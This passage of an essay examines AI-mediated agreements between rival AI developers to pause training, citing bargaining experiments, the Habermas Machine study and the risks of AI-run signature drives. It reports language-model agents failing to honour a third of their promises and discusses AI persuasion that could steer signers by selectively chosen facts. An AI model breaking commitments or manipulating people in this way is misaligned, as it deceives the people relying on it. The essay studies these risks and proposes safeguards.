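They could avoid this by each naming a favourite length and pausing for the shorter of the two. A then gets its four weeks. B can't lengthen the pause by exaggerating, and could only shorten it by naming less than four, so neither gains by lying. This is the conditional promise to pause for as long as the other does, up to a limit. But if B had needed at least five weeks, the rule would have produced no deal, even though A would have accepted five.

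Using such a mediator would require a good deal of trust:

- **In the program.** Both developers have to inspect the code and know that the mediator is running that version. Secure hardware can supply proof of this, but researchers have broken into some earlier designs.
- **In the model.** A language model might favour one side, and the developers themselves make the most capable ones. Comparing two numbers doesn't require a language model. It would be useful only for conditions written in words, such as an exemption for safety research.
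- **In the limit on questions.** If A knew that B's minimum was somewhere between one and 16 weeks, four yes-or-no answers would be enough to find it. A "yes" should therefore commit both developers, so that nobody can use the mediator just to gather information.
- **In each other, afterwards.** The mediator can't tell whether either developer actually stops training.

A fuller safety agreement, covering security, testing and exemptions, would be harder to mediate because, like buying a house, it involves many preferences. Shahidi and colleagues note that an AI agent can sell a house knowing little more than how its owner weighs price against speed, while an agent buying one has to understand dozens of preferences, and small errors can add up.

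### How well machines mediate and negotiate

The best-known trial of AI mediation involved opinions instead of contracts. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote down their view on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it.

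Across the experiments, with 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time in a direct comparison, and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together, and the successful statements included dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position. The findings were replicated in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

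A margin of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. More importantly, participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas a developer that endorses a pause may lose its lead. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI can find wording people like than that it can get rivals to make sacrifices.

Wyse and colleagues tested bargains that had stakes, though only within a game. Two language-model agents each had to cross a small board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One held red chips and the other blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to pay for each other's later steps, but on average they failed to honour 32 per cent of those promises.

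Some agents could also negotiate a binding contract before they moved. In one version, a program carried out the agreed terms. In another, the agents' conversation served as the contract, and a separate model decided which moves it covered. The table gives results for boards that neither player could cross alone:

| Type of contract | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
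| Conversation, interpreted by a model | 46% |
| Terms written as code | 79% |

The conversational and coded contracts covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for the agents to finish. But agents with conversational contracts arranged fewer extra trades, often reasoning that the contract already provided for them. An informal understanding between AI developers could do similar harm if it made them feel safe enough to stop negotiating.

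On other boards, only the stronger player could finish alone. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A leading AI developer in the stronger player's position would have little reason to sign one. The stronger player did better when the agents instead negotiated over points. By making take-it-or-leave-it offers, it secured an average of 7.4 points more than it gave up. Reaching the goal was worth 20 points.

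Wyse and colleagues had each of their six models play only against itself, so their results can't show whether a stronger model gets better terms from a weaker one. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared models as buyers and sellers in *The Automated but Risky Game* and found that some secured significantly better deals for their users than others. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable offers. This difference in skill complicates a pacing agreement, because the developer with the best model would also have the best negotiator. The rivals could all use the same model, or they could choose a rule that leaves little room for skill, such as one where two developers each state a pause length and both pause for the shorter one.

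### Explaining a contract to most of humanity

In a 2025 comment on Duettmann's chapter, Nathan Helm-Burger imagined a governance contract so good that a supermajority of humanity would sign it if someone personally explained it to them, along with what would probably happen without it. He suggested that language models could hold those conversations, since explaining complicated legal documents interactively seemed well within their near-term abilities. He saw this as a way out of the race without force, provided it could reach nearly everyone before a short deadline.

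The computing is probably manageable. Suppose two thirds of six billion adults must sign within 90 days, each after a half-hour conversation. That is two billion hours of conversation, or about 930,000 conversations at once. Doing this with people would take 2.8 million staff working eight hours a day without a day off, after recruiting and training them in every language.

Reaching people would be harder. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about a quarter of the world's population was still offline in 2025. If the same share of adults is offline, only 4.5 billion could have the conversation on their own devices, and 89 per cent of them would have to sign. A government that disliked the contract could block the service. The organizers would also have to ensure that each signature came from a different person. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one person can use AI agents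 to run many false identities, and that logins don't prevent this. Systems that prove someone is a unique human, for example by scanning the iris, work only if a great many people adopt them.

Forethought's analysis suggests another obstacle. When the threshold is below 100 per cent, a self-interested person gains from signing only if their signature might decide the outcome. Suppose a contract needs 90 per cent of a population to sign, and everyone else independently has a 90 per cent chance of signing. One person's signature has about a 1 in 24 chance of being decisive among 1,000 people, but only about a 1 in 67,000 chance among eight billion. In the larger population, a self-interested person would gain from signing only if the contract's benefit to them were about 34,000 times the burden it placed on them.

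That may matter less here than it would for a tax, because most people would give up very little by signing a contract that restrains AI developers. But for the same reason, their signatures wouldn't restrain anyone. Even if four billion people signed, the race would continue if the leading developers and their governments refused. A contract signed only by those developers and governments could slow it.

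Mass support could still help indirectly. Signers might promise to stop buying from a developer that broke the rules, although each would be tempted to keep using the best product and leave the boycott to others. They could also press legislators, who can bind developers, but the signature drive would then be a campaign for a law and would depend on how quickly legislatures acted.

### When explanation becomes persuasion

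AI tools that can explain a contract to billions of people can also persuade them to sign it. Hackenburg and colleagues found in the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donation result is more worrying for a signature drive because it shows that AI can change what people do with their own money as well as what they say they believe.

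A system can persuade unfairly without stating anything false, by choosing which facts each listener hears. In Helm-Burger's plan, the account of what will happen without the contract is especially sensitive, because nobody knows what will happen and a frightening forecast is likely to win more signatures than a cautious one. The deadline would also add pressure. In Wyse and colleagues' bargaining games played for points, agents that stressed the deadline got slightly better terms when both players needed a deal.

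Before collecting signatures, the organizers could run a pilot to measure how much the system's instructions affect whether people sign. They would randomly assign people to a system told to explain the contract neutrally, persuade them to sign, or discourage them from signing. If 62, 65 and 58 per cent signed, respectively, people would mostly be responding to the contract. If the figures were 55, 80 and 30 per cent, the result would depend mainly on the instructions, and a large majority for the contract would be weak evidence that people supported it.

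Several safeguards would make consent more meaningful:

- Everyone signs the same short text, and nothing the AI adds in conversation has legal force. Otherwise four billion people might have four billion slightly different agreements.
- People choose which AI explains the contract to them, and can hear from one that opposes it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from those that a platform supplies, which may steer users towards what suits the platform. Krier's public funding could pay for independent agents for people who can't afford them.
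- Independent auditors test the explanations in every language and publish the instructions behind them.
- A signature takes effect only after a waiting period. European consumers already have 14 days to cancel most online purchases.

A 14-day wait would use up almost a sixth of a 90-day campaign, and a neutral explanation would probably win fewer signatures than a persuasive one. Organizers who believed a catastrophe was close would be under great pressure to drop these safeguards, so someone else should control them.

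### What people have used so far

A mediator that keeps bids secret has already worked in a real market, without a language model. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts for growing sugar beet using secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for calculating a result from secret inputs. The farmers didn't want their bids to show Danisco, the only company that bought their beet, how well their businesses were doing. Three computers jointly calculated the market price, and none of them could read an individual bid. But the farmers were trading one standard product under contracts that courts already enforced.

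AI mediators have much less of a track record. The British citizens' assembly was an experiment whose results bound nobody, and the contracts that Wyse and colleagues studied existed only inside a game. No rival AI developers have publicly reported reaching an agreement through an AI mediator, and nobody has put a governance contract to the public as Helm-Burger proposed. Krier expects people to start by letting agents settle disputes over the office thermostat and household chores, and to trust them with larger disputes as they prove useful. Two developers that wanted to agree on the length of a pause could start sooner, because they would need only a simple program and one number from each.
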